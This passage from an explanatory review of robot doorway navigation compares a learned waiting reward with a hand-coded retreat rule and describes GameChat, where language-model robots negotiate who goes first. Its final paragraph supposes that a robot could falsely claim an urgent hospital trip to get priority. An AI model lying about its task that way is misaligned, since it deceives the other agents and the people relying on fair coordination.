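Kathuria and colleagues tested the robot in 13 new encounters, five times each. ORCA alone got stuck in all but three of them. For comparison, they also wrote a simple rule that sent the robot back to its starting point to wait if both agents moved less than 10 centimetres in ten seconds.

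| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| ORCA with the hand-coded retreat | about 82% |
| Learned reward without smoothing | about 82% |
| Learned reward with smoothing | about 92% |

In the encounters where ORCA alone got stuck, the robot took about 30 seconds longer with the hand-coded retreat than with the learned reward, and the person took about 20 seconds longer. With the hand-coded retreat, the robot drove into a standoff, waited for the rule to detect it, and then drove all the way back to its starting point, which in two encounters was also in the person's way. With the learned reward, the robot avoided these delays by moving to a suitable place before a standoff began.

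The comparison shows how much a good waiting place helps, but the hand-coded rule is a weak baseline. A rule that stopped the robot beside the opening as soon as it detected someone approaching might have closed much of the gap. The ten-percentage-point difference in success is also only about six or seven runs out of 65.

The simulated person never backs off, so the robot always has to yield. If two robots with this learned reward met at the opening, both might wait, but Kathuria and colleagues did not test that case.

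### What messages add at a doorway

*GameChat* makes it possible to compare silent robots with robots that talk. In its simulations, each robot is taking someone to a hospital, an airport or a grocery store, and only that robot knows which. When two robots see each other, their language models exchange up to four messages each to agree on whose task is more urgent. The robot with the more urgent task then drives at full speed, and the other slows just enough to reach the doorway as the first leaves it.

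If the robots cannot talk or do not agree in time, they fall back on a rule: whichever is nearer to the doorway goes first. Suppose the nearer robot is d₁ metres from the doorway, the other is d₂ metres away, and each robot is l metres long. The nearer one clears the doorway after travelling d₁ + l metres at full speed, so the other has to cover d₂ metres in the same time:

speed of the robot that yields = full speed × d₂/(d₁ + l)

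Neither robot gains by breaking this rule. The nearer one is already going as fast as it can, and the other would collide if it went any faster.

The table gives averages over 18 versions of each scenario. The figures for messages are from the less favourable case, in which the robots are already on a collision course when they start communicating.

| Scenario | Method | Deadlocks | More urgent robot goes first | More urgent robot arrives | Last robot arrives |
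|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | Collision avoidance only | 18 of 18 | – | – | – |
| Doorway | Nearer robot first, no messages | 0 | 50% | 10.73 s | 11.27 s |
| Doorway | Messages | 0 | 100% | 10.47 s | 11.60 s |
| Intersection | Collision avoidance only | 6 of 18 | 50% | 11.30 s | 12.40 s |
| Intersection | Nearer robot first, no messages | 0 | 50% | 10.80 s | 11.60 s |
| Intersection | Messages | 0 | 100% | 10.27 s | 11.87 s |

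The silent rule prevents every deadlock. Messages let each robot take the other's urgency into account, which it cannot observe. With messages, the robot with the more urgent task arrives 0.3 to 0.5 seconds earlier, and the last robot arrives about 0.3 seconds later. An exchange takes 2.8 seconds on average, but the robots keep driving during it.

The silent rule is easier to apply here than in a corridor because both robots approach the doorway from the same side, so one only has to slow down and neither has to back out. The simulation also gives each robot the other's exact position. With noisy sensors, the robots could get different answers about which of them was nearer, a problem that also affected the priority rule in Qi and colleagues' simulations.

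The language models in these tests reported their tasks honestly in their messages, but a robot could falsely claim to be on its way to a hospital. *GameChat* leaves this problem to future work. Lying would not help a robot under the silent rule, which depends only on where the robots are.
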